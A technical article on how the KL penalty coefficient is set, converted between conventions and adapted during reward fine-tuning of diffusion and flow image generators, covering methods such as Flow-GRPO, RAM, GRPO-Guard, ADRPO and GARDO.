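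RAM also omits the time weight that would turn a velocity anchor into a path KL, but the omission matters less than it would for a separate penalty. The derivation leads to a regression on the steering added to the base sampler, which would put a weight of 4/σ_t² on the squared velocity error. Bergmeister and colleagues dropped this weight because it underweights the early steps that shape the trajectory, and they found that stable training required dropping it. RAM combines the reward correction and the pull to the base model in one target, so the weight would have multiplied both. A network that could fit the target at every time would therefore reach the same solution with or without the weight, whereas changing the time weight on a separate penalty changes the solution.

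### Sums, averages and the size of the image

The path KL is a sum over steps. The Δt in the formula only partly compensates for the number of steps, because a finer grid reaches smaller values of *t*, where (1−t)/t is larger. If the velocity difference were the same size at every step, 40 equal steps would give 1.7 times the total of 10 steps. Code that averages over steps also divides the penalty by the number of steps. This is harmless if the code averages the reward term over steps too, but if it averages only the penalty, the effective coefficient is divided by 10 or 40.

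Some methods train on only a few steps. Ping and colleagues describe MixGRPO, which saves computation by adding noise at one or two selected steps and sampling deterministically for the rest. The penalty can then cover only the noisy steps, and its strength depends on where they fall. With ten equal steps, the same velocity difference produces a penalty 36 times as large at t = 0.2 as at t = 0.9. VeRL-Omni, a training library that implements the method of Liu and colleagues, has separate settings for the KL coefficient, the noise level, the number of noisy steps and the range of positions they can take. Its text-rendering example uses two noisy steps. Anyone who copies a KL coefficient from such a configuration has to copy the other settings too.

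Image size matters because the penalty includes a squared difference for every number in the encoded image. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium encodes a 512 × 512 image as 65,536 numbers. A true KL divergence sums the squared differences, whereas the usual squared-error function in machine-learning libraries averages them. A penalty that averages needs a coefficient 65,536 times as large to have the same effect, which can turn a coefficient of a few thousandths into one of several hundred. The factor cancels if the code also averages the log-probabilities in the reward term.

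Resolution changes the strength of a given β even when two systems share the convention. The encoding has four times as many numbers at 1024 × 1024 as at 512 × 512, so the same average change per number produces four times the KL divergence. The reward doesn't grow with resolution, so a β chosen at 512 × 512 restrains fine-tuning more at 1024 × 1024.

Classifier-free guidance can add another factor. At guidance strength *w*, the sampler combines two velocity predictions, *w* times the one made with the prompt plus 1−*w* times the one made without it. If fine-tuning changes only the prediction made with the prompt, a penalty on the combined velocity is *w*² times the penalty on that prediction, or 16 times at *w* = 4.

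### Coefficients attached to the reward

Multiplying the reward by *s*, as RAM does, has the same optimum as dividing the penalty by *s*. Passaro and colleagues build on RAM but have two coefficients, one for each part of the target:

$$v_{\text{target}}=v_\theta+\beta\,(v_{\text{base}}-v_\theta)+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,A\,\big(\epsilon-x_0-v_{\text{old}}\big)$$

Here A is the image's advantage, and v_old is a slowly updated copy of the model that generated it. Training settles when the two corrections cancel on average, which gives

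$$v_\theta-v_{\text{base}}=\frac{1}{\alpha\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A\,(\epsilon-x_0-v_{\text{old}})\big]$$

Only the product αβ affects where training settles, so αβ is the KL coefficient in the sense used here. In this notation, the original RAM has β = 1 and its reward multiplier is 1/α. With a multiplier of 100, its KL coefficient is 0.01, while β = 3 and β = 5 give coefficients of 0.03 and 0.05. These are three and five times the original coefficient. Comparing β directly with 0.01 would make them look hundreds of times higher.

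Doubling both β and 1/α keeps αβ the same, so the model still settles at the same point, but the corrections double in size. With plain gradient descent, this acts like a higher learning rate, so a model that stops training before it settles can end up at a different point.

### Dividing by the spread of the reward

The advantage hides another conversion, because computing it divides the reward by the group's standard deviation, σ_r. At a given moment in training, Flow-GRPO's objective is then

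$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[r]-\bar r}{\sigma_r}-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{1}{\sigma_r}\Big(\mathbb{E}[r]-\bar r-\beta\sigma_r\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big)$$

The β in the configuration file is in standard deviations of the reward per nat, so the coefficient in the original reward's units is βσ_r. Normalization removes the difference in scale between PickScore, whose values are around 22, and GenEval, whose maximum is 1. That difference therefore doesn't explain why Liu and colleagues used different coefficients for the two rewards.

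The spread also changes as the model improves. For a pass/fail reward with success rate *q*, the standard deviation is √(q(1−q)). This is 0.48 at 63% and 0.22 at 95%. A constant β of 0.004 thus starts at 0.0019 in raw reward units and falls to about 0.0009. The training code holds the coefficient fixed while the penalty loses more than half its strength relative to the reward. (GenEval training gives partial credit, so its actual spread will differ.)

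The finite group size has a second effect. Flow-GRPO draws 24 images per prompt. If 23 succeed and one fails, the standard deviation is 0.20, and the failure gets an advantage of about −4.8. If all 24 succeed, every advantage is zero and only the penalty acts on that group. All 24 succeed in 29% of groups at a success rate of 95%, and in 79% of groups at 99%. So when the model nearly always succeeds on a prompt, the reward affects the update strongly in some groups, while in others the penalty only moves the model back towards the base.

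The strength of a given β also varies between prompts. If the model succeeds on one prompt half the time and on another 95% of the time, the standard deviations are 0.50 and 0.22, so the same β is more than twice as strong on the first prompt in raw units. Bergmeister and colleagues instead divide by a standard deviation pooled over all the images in a training step. They did this for stability, because a group of nearly identical rewards has a tiny standard deviation. Pooling also gives every prompt the same raw coefficient within a step, although that coefficient still changes between steps.

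The spread of a preference score such as PickScore can also shrink because different seeds start to give nearly the same picture. Dividing by the small standard deviation then magnifies the remaining differences, so the penalty weakens in raw reward units just as the images lose diversity. Methods that backpropagate through the raw reward, such as DRaFT, don't divide by the standard deviation, so their coefficient stays in the reward's own units throughout.

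### Converting one coefficient

Take Flow-GRPO's β = 0.004 for GenEval, at a = 0.7, and ask which reward multiplier it would correspond to in RAM. RAM's penalty refers to the memoryless schedule, so the noise factor changes from 3.16 to 2:

$$0.004\times\frac{3.16}{2}\approx 0.0063,\qquad \frac{1}{0.0063}\approx 158$$

Both methods normalize the reward, so to a first approximation, no further factor is needed. Bergmeister and colleagues used a multiplier of 100, so their penalty was about 1.6 times as strong as Flow-GRPO's. For PickScore, the same calculation converts 0.001 to 0.0016, which corresponds to a multiplier of about 630. RAM used 1000, so its penalty was weaker than Flow-GRPO's. In the runs at β = 3 and β = 5, also with a multiplier of 100, the penalties were about five and eight times as strong as Flow-GRPO's on the same rewards.

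For a method that maximizes the raw reward, 0.0063 must also be multiplied by σ_r. Under the pass/fail approximation, this gives 0.0030 at a success rate of 63% and 0.0014 at 95%, so a fixed coefficient can match only one of these values.

The conversion to a separate velocity anchor fails for a different reason: the required coefficient changes with the timestep t. Matching Flow-GRPO's penalty would take an anchor coefficient of 0.0063·(1−t)/t, which is 0.0007 at t = 0.9, 0.0063 at t = 0.5 and 0.057 at t = 0.1. If the anchor averages over the encoded image while the reward term doesn't, the coefficient at t = 0.5 becomes about 415. Any constant coefficient is too strong at some steps and too weak at others, by a factor of up to 81 between t = 0.1 and t = 0.9.

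Even the conversion to RAM assumes that the tuned network predicts the exact velocity for its own images. Policy-gradient training at a = 0.7 doesn't enforce this, so the network may learn changes that behave differently under another sampler. The 158 is also approximate because of RAM's dropped term and its pooled standard deviation.

The anchor in AWM (Xue et al.) has no equivalent on this scale because its reference moves with the model.

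## Fixed coefficients and how they are picked

A coefficient that works in one system rarely suits another, so developers usually run a coefficient sweep, in which they train several models that differ only in β and keep the one with the best balance between reward and damage. Some teams judge that balance by looking at the images, some watch the KL during training, and some take the largest β that still reaches a target reward.

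### Judging by eye

In 2024, Jena and colleagues ran an early sweep of the penalty coefficient λ, trying eight values from 0.1 to 50. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 by backpropagating the reward through the last sampling step. The penalty was λ times the squared difference between the tuned and base networks' noise predictions. Each run took 32 GPU hours (four hours on eight H100s), so eight values for two models and two rewards come to about 1,000 GPU hours.

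SDXL's images looked best near λ = 10. Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that value, and its images looked best at 0.1, the lowest value in the sweep. The best setting for the smaller model could therefore be lower still. The two values that looked best differ a hundredfold even though the models have the same basic network design and Jena and colleagues used the same method and rewards for both.

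The breakdown is odd, because increasing the penalty coefficient λ moves the optimum of the objective towards the base model, whose images were fine. The fault must therefore lie in the training process.

Looking at images can reveal faults that no metric in use covers, such as the same pose appearing for every seed. But the verdict depends on the viewer and the prompts, and another team can't reproduce it from a number.

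### Keeping the measured KL small and steady

Liu and colleagues tuned β for each task so that the KL stayed small and nearly constant during training. Monitoring the KL takes little extra compute, because the training code already computes it at every denoising step for the penalty. A rising KL can also show when a model is still moving away from the base model after its reward has levelled off.

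But they give no figure for "small", and a threshold from their runs wouldn't transfer to a system with a different noise level. The rule also doesn't determine which coefficient to use when several hold the KL steady at different levels.

Their published comparison is between the chosen coefficient and no penalty. On GenEval, both models reached the same reward, but the DeQA quality score fell to 2.77 without the penalty and stayed close to the base model's with it. Other scores on the DrawBench prompts followed the same pattern. Without the penalty, PickScore fell from 22.34 to 21.16 and a predictor of aesthetic ratings fell from 5.39 to 4.93. With it, PickScore was 22.37 and the aesthetic score fell only to 5.25.

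The KL penalty protected image quality on text rendering with little loss of reward, and it protected diversity on PickScore. Its main drawback was that it slowed early progress, so the penalized models needed longer training to reach the same reward. Over-optimization still occurred on certain prompts.

These results are good evidence that a moderate penalty beats none on GenEval and text rendering. They don't show that 0.004 is better than 0.002 or 0.01, because Liu and colleagues report no runs at other non-zero values. Compute may be the reason, since the GenEval curves in another of their experiments extend to roughly 4,000 GPU hours.

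### Does a penalty do more than early stopping?

Liu and colleagues argue that a KL penalty isn't equivalent to early stopping, because the penalized model eventually reaches the same reward as an unpenalized one with its image quality intact. If the penalty only slowed the model's movement along a fixed path, a developer could train once without it, save checkpoints, and pick the best one afterwards, with no need to choose β.

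Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had found the opposite for language models. They used a large reward model as the gold standard and trained smaller ones on its labels to serve as proxies. A KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier but did not change the curve of gold score against KL divergence from the starting model. In an online discussion of the paper, they said that early stopping alone could reach any point on that curve. They added that they were less confident in this result because they had seen it change with other training settings.

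The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Gao and colleagues compared models at equal KL and Liu and colleagues compared them at equal reward. In the language experiments, the penalty left the gold score at a given KL unchanged but widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, so it raised the proxy score. A penalized model therefore needs less KL to reach a given proxy score. Once the gold score is past its peak, less KL means a better gold score. So the language results imply that, late in training, the penalized model should look better at equal proxy reward, as Liu and colleagues saw.

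To settle whether a KL penalty works better than early stopping for images, someone would have to plot quality against KL for both kinds of run. Liu and colleagues plot reward against training steps. Their comparison also depends on when they scored the model trained without a penalty. GenEval scores have little room to rise above 0.95, so a model can stay near that level for a long time while its images get worse. That model's DeQA score of 2.77 is evidence against early stopping only if they measured it soon after the model first reached 0.95.

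The settings differ in other ways that could matter:

- A language model's steps are the words of its answer, so the sum of the per-step divergences is the KL of the finished text. For an image generator, the same sum also counts changes in how the picture forms.
- When every image in a GenEval group earns full marks, only the penalty acts. Stopping early can't reproduce its pull back towards the base model.
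- Gao and colleagues trained with PPO, which limits how far each update can move the model from its recent version. They point out that this limit works as an implicit penalty, and that it led to less over-optimization than the explicit one, for reasons they didn't know. In Flow-GRPO, the corresponding limit partly fails.

### Repairing the clipping instead

This limit is called clipping. After generating a batch of images, training computes an importance ratio for each denoising step, which is the step's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated the image. For an image with above-average reward, the update stops making a step more likely once its ratio exceeds 1 + ε, where ε is a small number. For an image with below-average reward, the update stops making a step less likely once its ratio drops below 1 − ε.

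Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, explain why this goes wrong in flow models. Each step is a Gaussian, and an update shifts its mean. If *s* is the size of the shift in standard deviations, their formula for the ratio reduces to

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-\Delta t}|x_t)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_{t-\Delta t}|x_t)}=-\frac{s^2}{2}-s\,z$$

where *z* is a standard normal random number. The first term is always negative, so most ratios are below 1. The share above 1 is 31% when s = 1, 16% when s = 2 and only 2% when s = 4. Steps from good images therefore seldom reach the upper limit, and training keeps making them more likely. In the Flow-GRPO runs that Wang and colleagues examined, no step ever reached the upper limit. Steps fell below the lower limit in large numbers, but only at the end of sampling.

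Their remedy, regulated clipping, adds s²/2 back to the logarithm and rescales the result so that its spread no longer depends on the noise schedule. They also reweight the steps, which cut the variation in gradient size between steps from about twentyfold in Flow-GRPO to about 2.5-fold.

The method was tested on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without a KL penalty. Over-optimization was checked using the average of three learned preference scores, scaled so that the base model gets 1.

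| Training reward | Flow-GRPO: reward | Flow-GRPO: preference average | Regulated clipping: reward | Regulated clipping: preference average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Text rendering | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| PickScore | 23.1 | 1.16 | 23.3 | 1.20 |

The repair removes nearly all of the loss on text rendering but less than a third of the loss on GenEval. Some of the gain could come from the lower learning rate, which was also cut to a third of Flow-GRPO's.

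The supplement to *GRPO-Guard* compares regulated clipping to a KL penalty on text rendering. Wang and colleagues trained Flow-GRPO and their own method, each with and without a penalty at β = 0.04. The penalty slowed Flow-GRPO substantially. Regulated clipping learned faster and reached a higher preference average, and it kept its advantage over Flow-GRPO when both had the penalty.

This doesn't show that clipping can replace a well-chosen penalty. The coefficient of 0.04 is ten times the value that Liu and colleagues report for the same task, and a penalty that strong would likely slow learning. The difference might be one of convention, since omitting the step length Δt = 0.1 from the denominator of the per-step KL would account for a factor of ten. A fair test would need to sweep β for both methods.

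The two teams' GenEval results even favour the penalty. Liu and colleagues' model, trained with the penalty, scored 1.03 on ImageReward, above the base model's 0.87. Wang and colleagues' model, trained with regulated clipping and no penalty, scored 0.87, below the base model's 1.06. The teams used different test prompts, so only the direction of change is comparable.

### The largest coefficient that still reaches the target

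Passaro and colleagues published a more systematic sweep in October 2026. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with RAM and varied only β, which in these runs is 100 times the KL coefficient. They ran each setting with three random seeds. Each run had a budget of 288 GPU hours for GenEval or 144 for text rendering. The main sweeps covered four values of β on GenEval and five on text rendering, for a total budget of about 5,600 GPU hours.

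They chose the largest β for which all three seeds reached the highest target reward, because a larger β keeps the model closer to the base and a smaller one would give up fidelity unnecessarily. They tested the reward every ten training steps and measured each seed's drift and diversity at the first checkpoint that reached the target.

The table gives means and standard deviations over the three seeds. Drift is a Fréchet distance to the base model's images for the same prompt, computed from the features of an image-recognition network. Diversity is the average perceptual distance between images for the same prompt. The base model's diversity is 0.302 on the GenEval prompts and 0.258 on the text prompts.

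| Target | RAM's β | KL coefficient | Training steps to target | Drift | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval 0.95 | 1 | 0.01 | 157 ± 55 | 133 ± 16 | 0.163 ± 0.021 |
| GenEval 0.95 | 2 | 0.02 | 143 ± 15 | 117 ± 2 | 0.170 ± 0.009 |
| GenEval 0.95 | 3 | 0.03 | 187 ± 21 | 113 ± 3 | 0.184 ± 0.006 |
| GenEval 0.95 | 4 | 0.04 | not reached by every seed | – | – |
| Text rendering 0.96 | 2 | 0.02 | 67 ± 12 | 219 ± 24 | 0.128 ± 0.010 |
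| Text rendering 0.96 | 3 | 0.03 | not reached by every seed | – | – |
| Text rendering 0.96 | 4 | 0.04 | 123 ± 15 | 138 ± 7 | 0.185 ± 0.004 |
| Text rendering 0.96 | 5 | 0.05 | 137 ± 6 | 137 ± 5 | 0.192 ± 0.005 |
| Text rendering 0.96 | 6 | 0.06 | not reached by every seed | – | – |

The effect is largest on text rendering. Raising β from 2 to 4 cut drift by more than a third and increased diversity from half to about 70% of the base model's level, but it nearly doubled the training time. Going from 4 to 5 changed little. For GenEval, β = 3 was somewhat better than β = 2 on the benchmark's own prompts, but the two were practically equal on the more varied DrawBench prompts, with drift of 122 and 123.

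Even with early stopping, the strength of the penalty affects where an image generator ends up at a given reward. Passaro and colleagues scored each model as soon as it reached the target reward, so the weakly penalized models had no extra time to deteriorate at a constant reward, but they had still drifted further than the strongly penalized ones. However, the sweep doesn't include a run without a penalty, and it measures drift in image features instead of KL.

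The rule is sensitive to the target. It gives β = 3 for a GenEval score of 0.95 and β = 2 for 0.96, because β = 2 was the only value at which all three seeds reached 0.96. At β = 2, drift was 120 and diversity was 0.174. In the pass/fail calculation for an ideal model, the same change of target lowers the coefficient by only about 9%.

Chance also strongly affects which settings pass. On text rendering, β = 3 failed although 2, 4 and 5 succeeded, which no theory of the penalty predicts. If a single run at some β has an 80% chance of reaching the target, all three seeds succeed only 51% of the time, so the rule rejects a good setting in almost half of all sweeps. Testing on a finite set of prompts adds more noise, since a checkpoint can reach the target through a lucky evaluation. Passaro and colleagues used the full test set of prompts for this selection, so the rewards at the chosen checkpoints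 are probably slightly too high.

A chosen coefficient also holds only for the exact objective it was picked for. Passaro and colleagues' own method adds reward terms to RAM to preserve diversity or closeness to the base model. On text rendering, the two versions that pull towards the base model no longer reached 0.96 at β = 5, so Passaro and colleagues had to lower β to 4.

### Trouble at both ends of the range

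When large coefficients fail here, the penalized optimum itself is unlikely to be below the target. An ideal model that starts at a 63% success rate can reach 95% with a coefficient as large as about 0.41 in raw reward units. RAM's β = 4 on GenEval corresponds to only about 0.01 to 0.02 in those units, after allowing for the spread of the reward. Even if the ideal calculation were wrong by a factor of ten, the optimum would still be above 95%.

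The training curves point to instability instead. At β = 4 on GenEval, all three seeds peaked between steps 170 and 240 and then declined, and one collapsed. Passaro and colleagues don't explain why. One possible cause is overshooting. RAM corrects the model by β times its distance from the base model. With plain gradient descent and an effective step size η, each update multiplies that distance by 1 − ηβ. If ηβ is greater than 2, the model moves past the base model and ends up further from it than before. Overshooting could also explain why Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down under strong penalties.

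But it can't be the whole explanation, because the text rendering runs used the same optimizer and learning rate and didn't collapse at far larger coefficients. Their reward peaked at 0.950 for β = 8 and 0.923 for β = 12, both below the target of 0.96. Each coefficient was run only once. The runs also improved slowly, so longer training might have raised the scores.

Small coefficients make results vary more across seeds. At β = 1 on GenEval, the standard deviations of the drift measures across seeds were 3 to 10 times those at β = 2 and 3. The reward sometimes fell by up to 0.037 from its previous best, though it always recovered. On text rendering, the standard deviations at β = 2 were 4 to 6 times those at β = 4 and 5, and a single run at β = 1 collapsed after its peak.

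Three seeds give only a rough estimate of spread. If two settings had the same true spread and normally distributed results, the first would still show a standard deviation at least three times the second's in one comparison out of ten. The pattern is more convincing than a single comparison because it appears on both tasks. Liu and colleagues saw something similar when they tuned the equivalent coefficient in Flow-DPO, a competing method that learns from pairs of better and worse images. Smaller values weren't always better, and very small ones could make training collapse.

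A single run is therefore a poor basis for judging a small β. At β = 1, the three GenEval seeds took 160, 100 and 210 steps to reach 0.95. On average, β = 2 was slightly faster, but the second seed alone would have made β = 1, the weakest penalty, look fastest.

### Why a second reward model is a poor selector

One shortcut is to train on one reward and choose β using another, such as ImageReward. Passaro and colleagues tracked ImageReward and diversity while training on GenEval with β = 1.

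| | ImageReward, GenEval prompts | Diversity, GenEval prompts | ImageReward, DrawBench | Diversity, DrawBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.84 | 0.302 | 0.86 | 0.274 |
| After 30 steps | 1.12 | 0.179 | 1.03 | 0.186 |

In 30 steps, the model lost about 40% of its diversity on the GenEval prompts, while its ImageReward score rose by a third. From step 120 onwards, ImageReward on those prompts stayed between 1.19 and 1.23, and diversity was roughly half the base model's. A developer who picked the checkpoint or coefficient by looking only at ImageReward would have missed the loss of diversity.

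This happens because ImageReward scores one image at a time, so its scores can't reflect how similar the images for a prompt have become. Any other reward that scores single images has the same limitation, however well it matches human taste.

Adding preference scores to the training reward doesn't solve the problem either. Passaro and colleagues tested a released DiffusionNFT model trained on a combination of GenEval, PickScore and similar rewards. Its ImageReward on the GenEval prompts was 1.48, compared with 0.84 for the base model, but its diversity was 0.102, about a third of the base model's.

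A second reward model can still be used to detect a badly chosen coefficient when the images deteriorate. On text rendering, the base model's average ImageReward on the task's own prompts was 1.00. At β = 2 the average was 0.55, low enough to rule out that setting. But it was 1.06 at β = 4 and 1.04 at β = 5, a difference smaller than the variation between seeds, so ImageReward couldn't be used to choose between the two best candidates. Passaro and colleagues instead relied on drift and diversity, measured on 64 images for each of 256 prompts.

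## Coefficients that change during training

A coefficient sweep can take thousands of GPU hours, and the constant it finds suits only one objective. Several methods instead adjust β during training or give different images different coefficients. Adjusting β over time can avoid the need for a sweep or help a real optimizer that stops early, but it can't raise the reward–divergence frontier. An ideal optimizer ends at the tilted distribution for the final β, which it would also reach if β were held constant at that value.

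### Steering towards a target KL

The oldest of these methods comes from language models. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore fixed the KL they wanted and let β follow:

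$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\;0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t)$$

In one experiment, the target was 8 nats for continuations of 24 tokens. If the measured KL is 16 nats, the relative error is 1, the clip reduces it to 0.2, and β grows by 2%. If the KL stays that high, β doubles after ln 2 / ln 1.02 ≈ 35 updates. A KL of 80 nats would also raise β by 2% per update, because the change in β is proportional to the error only when the KL is within 20% of the target. At 8.8 nats, for example, β grows by 1%.

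The clip makes the controller change β slowly. That suited Ziegler and colleagues, whose runs on style tasks lasted about 2,000 batches, but image runs can be much shorter. In the sweep by Passaro and colleagues, one setting reached its text-rendering target in 67 steps on average. β can grow at most 3.8-fold in 67 updates, so its starting value still matters. The starting value also mattered in language-model work, where *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used adaptive KL control but still searched over starting coefficients from 0.2 to 0.4 and discarded any run that ended with a KL above 20.

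Training also begins at a KL of zero, so the controller first weakens the penalty. If the KL takes 100 updates to get near the target, β will have fallen to 13% of its starting value by then, and the KL can overshoot while β recovers. The target can also be too high. With a target of 5 nats in the earlier pass/fail example, β would keep falling long after the KL passed the 0.46 nats needed for a perfect score.

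*Pixelis* (2026) describes a faster controller, used to train an 8-billion-parameter model with a target KL of 0.15 nats per token. It responds to the current error, the accumulated error, and the latest change in the error. With the published settings, β doubles in nine updates if the KL stays at 0.30 nats per token, twice the target. Because responding to past error makes overshoot more likely, the controller caps the accumulated error and keeps β between 0.001 and 100. The settings are meant to give a rise time under 200 steps, but some image runs finish in fewer steps than that.

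With a KL target, rescaling the reward no longer matters, and the controller compensates if the spread of rewards shrinks during training. But the target still depends on how the KL is measured, including whether it is summed or averaged, the image resolution and the sampler's noise level. The two language-model targets above use different units; 8 nats over 24 tokens is 0.33 nats per token. The strength of the *Pixelis* controller's response also depends on the KL's units, because it doesn't divide the error by the target. If the same code summed the KL over a 100-token answer, it would react 100 times as strongly.

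Few controlled experiments have tested controllers that adjust β during training on image generators. Ziegler and colleagues introduced theirs to make runs comparable, a more modest aim than beating the best constant β.

### A cap on the divergence

Constrained training starts from a limit instead of a target: maximize the reward while keeping the KL at or below δ. *Maximize Your Diffusion* (2025) states the fine-tuning of diffusion models for control tasks in this form. The standard way to solve such a problem is to treat β as a dual variable, a price on the divergence that rises while the model exceeds the limit:

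$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,(\mathrm{KL}-\delta),\qquad \beta\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\beta+\eta\,(\mathrm{KL}-\delta)\big)$$

At the solution, β is the slope of the frontier at a divergence of δ. In the Gaussian example, where the ideal KL is 1/(2β²), a cap of 2 nats gives β = 0.5.

The step size η is hard to set because its upper limit depends on the cap. If the model reaches its optimum between updates, the Gaussian example settles at a cap of 2 nats only when η is below 0.25. At a cap of 8 nats, the limit is 0.031 because the KL there is much more sensitive to β. Above the limit, β oscillates. Ziegler and colleagues' rule avoids this by dividing the error by the target and changing β by a percentage. Near any target in this example, each update closes 20% of the remaining gap in log β.

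For an ideal model, no controller is necessary. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) keeps β fixed and attaches dual variables to safety constraints. It shows that the function that determines the best multipliers is convex and has an explicit form, so one can find them before training the model. The same reasoning works for a KL cap. The right β minimizes

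$$\beta\log Z_\beta+\beta\,\delta$$

and samples from the base model, scored by the reward, are enough to estimate the normalizer Z_β. In the pass/fail example, a cap of 0.29 nats gives β ≈ 0.41 before any training. Real training falls short of the frontier and usually penalizes the path KL, so the calculated value would be a starting point at best.

One can also reverse the constraint and minimize the KL while requiring a minimum reward. The multiplier then applies to the reward and corresponds to 1/β, so β falls as long as the reward is too low. Passaro and colleagues effectively solved this problem by hand when they chose the largest β that reached a GenEval score of 0.95. If the target were out of reach, an automatic version would keep lowering β towards zero, and the model would over-optimize.

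Dual training methods for diffusion models mostly address other problems. *Constrained Diffusion Models via Dual Training* (2024) fits a model to one distribution and constrains its denoising losses on others, with a separate multiplier for each constraint. *Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference* (2026) trains one network that takes the multipliers as input, then adjusts them during sampling without refitting the network after each update. Neither experiment shows whether a dual variable on the KL beats a tuned constant in reward fine-tuning.

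### ADRPO: strength from each image's advantage

*Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models* (ADRPO; Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) varies the coefficient from image to image. It sets the coefficient to β₀ − A, where A is the image's advantage, its reward minus the average for that prompt. The penalty is therefore weaker for images that score above the average and stronger for those below it. For images, β₀ is 1 and A is clipped to between −1 and 1, so the coefficient ranges from 0 to 2. The penalty keeps the model's velocity predictions close to the base model's, which the paper calls Wasserstein-2 regularization.

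The obvious danger is that an image exploiting a flaw in the proxy reward has a high advantage, so it gets the weakest penalty. But the rule works differently from how it looks, because the advantage also multiplies the reward part of the loss. For one image, with *u* as the velocity that leads to it, the loss is

$$A\,\|v_\theta-u\|^2+(\beta_0-A)\,\|v_\theta-v_{\text{base}}\|^2=\beta_0\,\|v_\theta-v_{\text{base}}\|^2-2A\,\langle v_\theta,\,u-v_{\text{base}}\rangle+\text{const}$$

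If both terms use the same clipped advantage and the same noisy image, the varying part of the anchor cancels the curvature of the reward term. What remains is a constant anchor of strength β₀ and a reward term that is linear in the prediction. Training settles where

$$v_\theta-v_{\text{base}}=\frac{1}{\beta_0}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A\,(u-v_{\text{base}})\big]$$

which is the form of RAM's solution with a fixed coefficient of β₀, except that RAM subtracts the velocity of a recent copy of the model instead of the base model's. For flow models, then, ADRPO amounts to a fixed coefficient with a different reward loss.

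The different loss could still help. *When Anchors Shift the Target* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens to images with negative advantages. For these images, the matching loss pushes the prediction away from *u*, and the push grows with the distance. Take β₀ = 1 and an image with A = −0.5. With a constant anchor, the best prediction for that image alone lies on the opposite side of v_base from *u*, and as far from v_base as *u* is. With ADRPO's rule, it lies half as far from v_base. At A = −1, the constant anchor exactly cancels the curvature of the push and the loss has no minimum. ADRPO's solution stays finite, so any benefit may come from stability.

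The main image experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Fan, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter Stable Diffusion 3 with CLIP score, a measure of how well an image matches its prompt, as the reward. CLIP score rose from 29.3 to 33.0, while diversity, measured as the distance between CLIP embeddings, was almost unchanged (5.13 against 5.08). The main fixed-coefficient competitor, ORW-CFM-W2, reached a CLIP score of 31.4 with a diversity of 3.86. But the two methods differ in their reward loss as well as their anchor, because ORW-CFM-W2 gives every image a non-negative weight and so can play down poor images but not push away from them. The paper also gives both methods the same nominal coefficient, which is no substitute for tuning the competitor. The experiment lacks a control with signed advantages and a constant anchor, run at several strengths.

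The language and audio experiments isolate the coefficient's effect better, because the baseline and ADRPO both use GRPO. The baseline has β = 0.04, and ADRPO uses β₀ = 0.04 with advantages clipped at ±0.04. GRPO's advantages typically have a magnitude of around 1, so nearly all of them are clipped. The coefficient is therefore almost always either zero, for better-than-average answers, or 0.08, for worse ones.

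On audio questions, this raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from GRPO's 74.2% to 76.0%. The test has about 1,000 questions, so sampling error alone is around 1.4 points for each score. The difference was much larger on a small language model, where the final reward was five times GRPO's. However, Fan, Wei and colleagues compared ADRPO with only one constant coefficient, and a different constant might have closed part of the gap. A wider clip of ±0.08 gave 75.7% on the audio test, even though it makes the coefficient negative for good answers, which rewards divergence.

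Cao and colleagues propose a related rule without a β₀. Better-than-average images get no anchor, and an image with a negative advantage gets an anchor of strength −A, just enough that the model's push away from the image doesn't grow. The anchor is a recent copy of the model and doesn't limit total drift, so they add a separate, constant penalty for diverging from the base model.

### GARDO: penalizing only suspicious images

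*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tries to identify the images whose proxy reward is least trustworthy and penalizes only those. It ranks each image within its batch by the proxy reward and by two auxiliary scores, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor. The signal of an untrustworthy reward is the share of the batch that the image beats on the proxy, minus the average share it beats on the other two. For example, if the proxy is text accuracy, an image that beats 95% of the batch on it, but only 20% on aesthetics and 30% on ImageReward, scores 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70.

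GARDO initially applies the KL penalty, with β = 0.04, to the 10% of images with the highest values. If the batch's average value rises above its maximum over the last 20 batches, that share grows by a tenth, and if the average falls below the minimum, the share shrinks by a tenth. GARDO also updates the penalty's reference model during training, and it multiplies positive advantages by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, which favours diversity.

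The gate misses any flaw that raises all three scores. It also leaves about 90% of the images unpenalized. The separate diversity term is important for these images because, without it, the best way to maximize reward can be to produce a single image per prompt.

He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval for 2,000 steps. In the table below, HPSv3 is a learned score of human preference, and diversity is the average distance between the features of images generated from the same prompt, apparently multiplied by 100.

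| Run | GenEval | ImageReward | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 0.83 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GRPO, β = 0.01, reward not divided by its spread | 0.81 | 0.97 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the diversity term | 0.95 | 0.90 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

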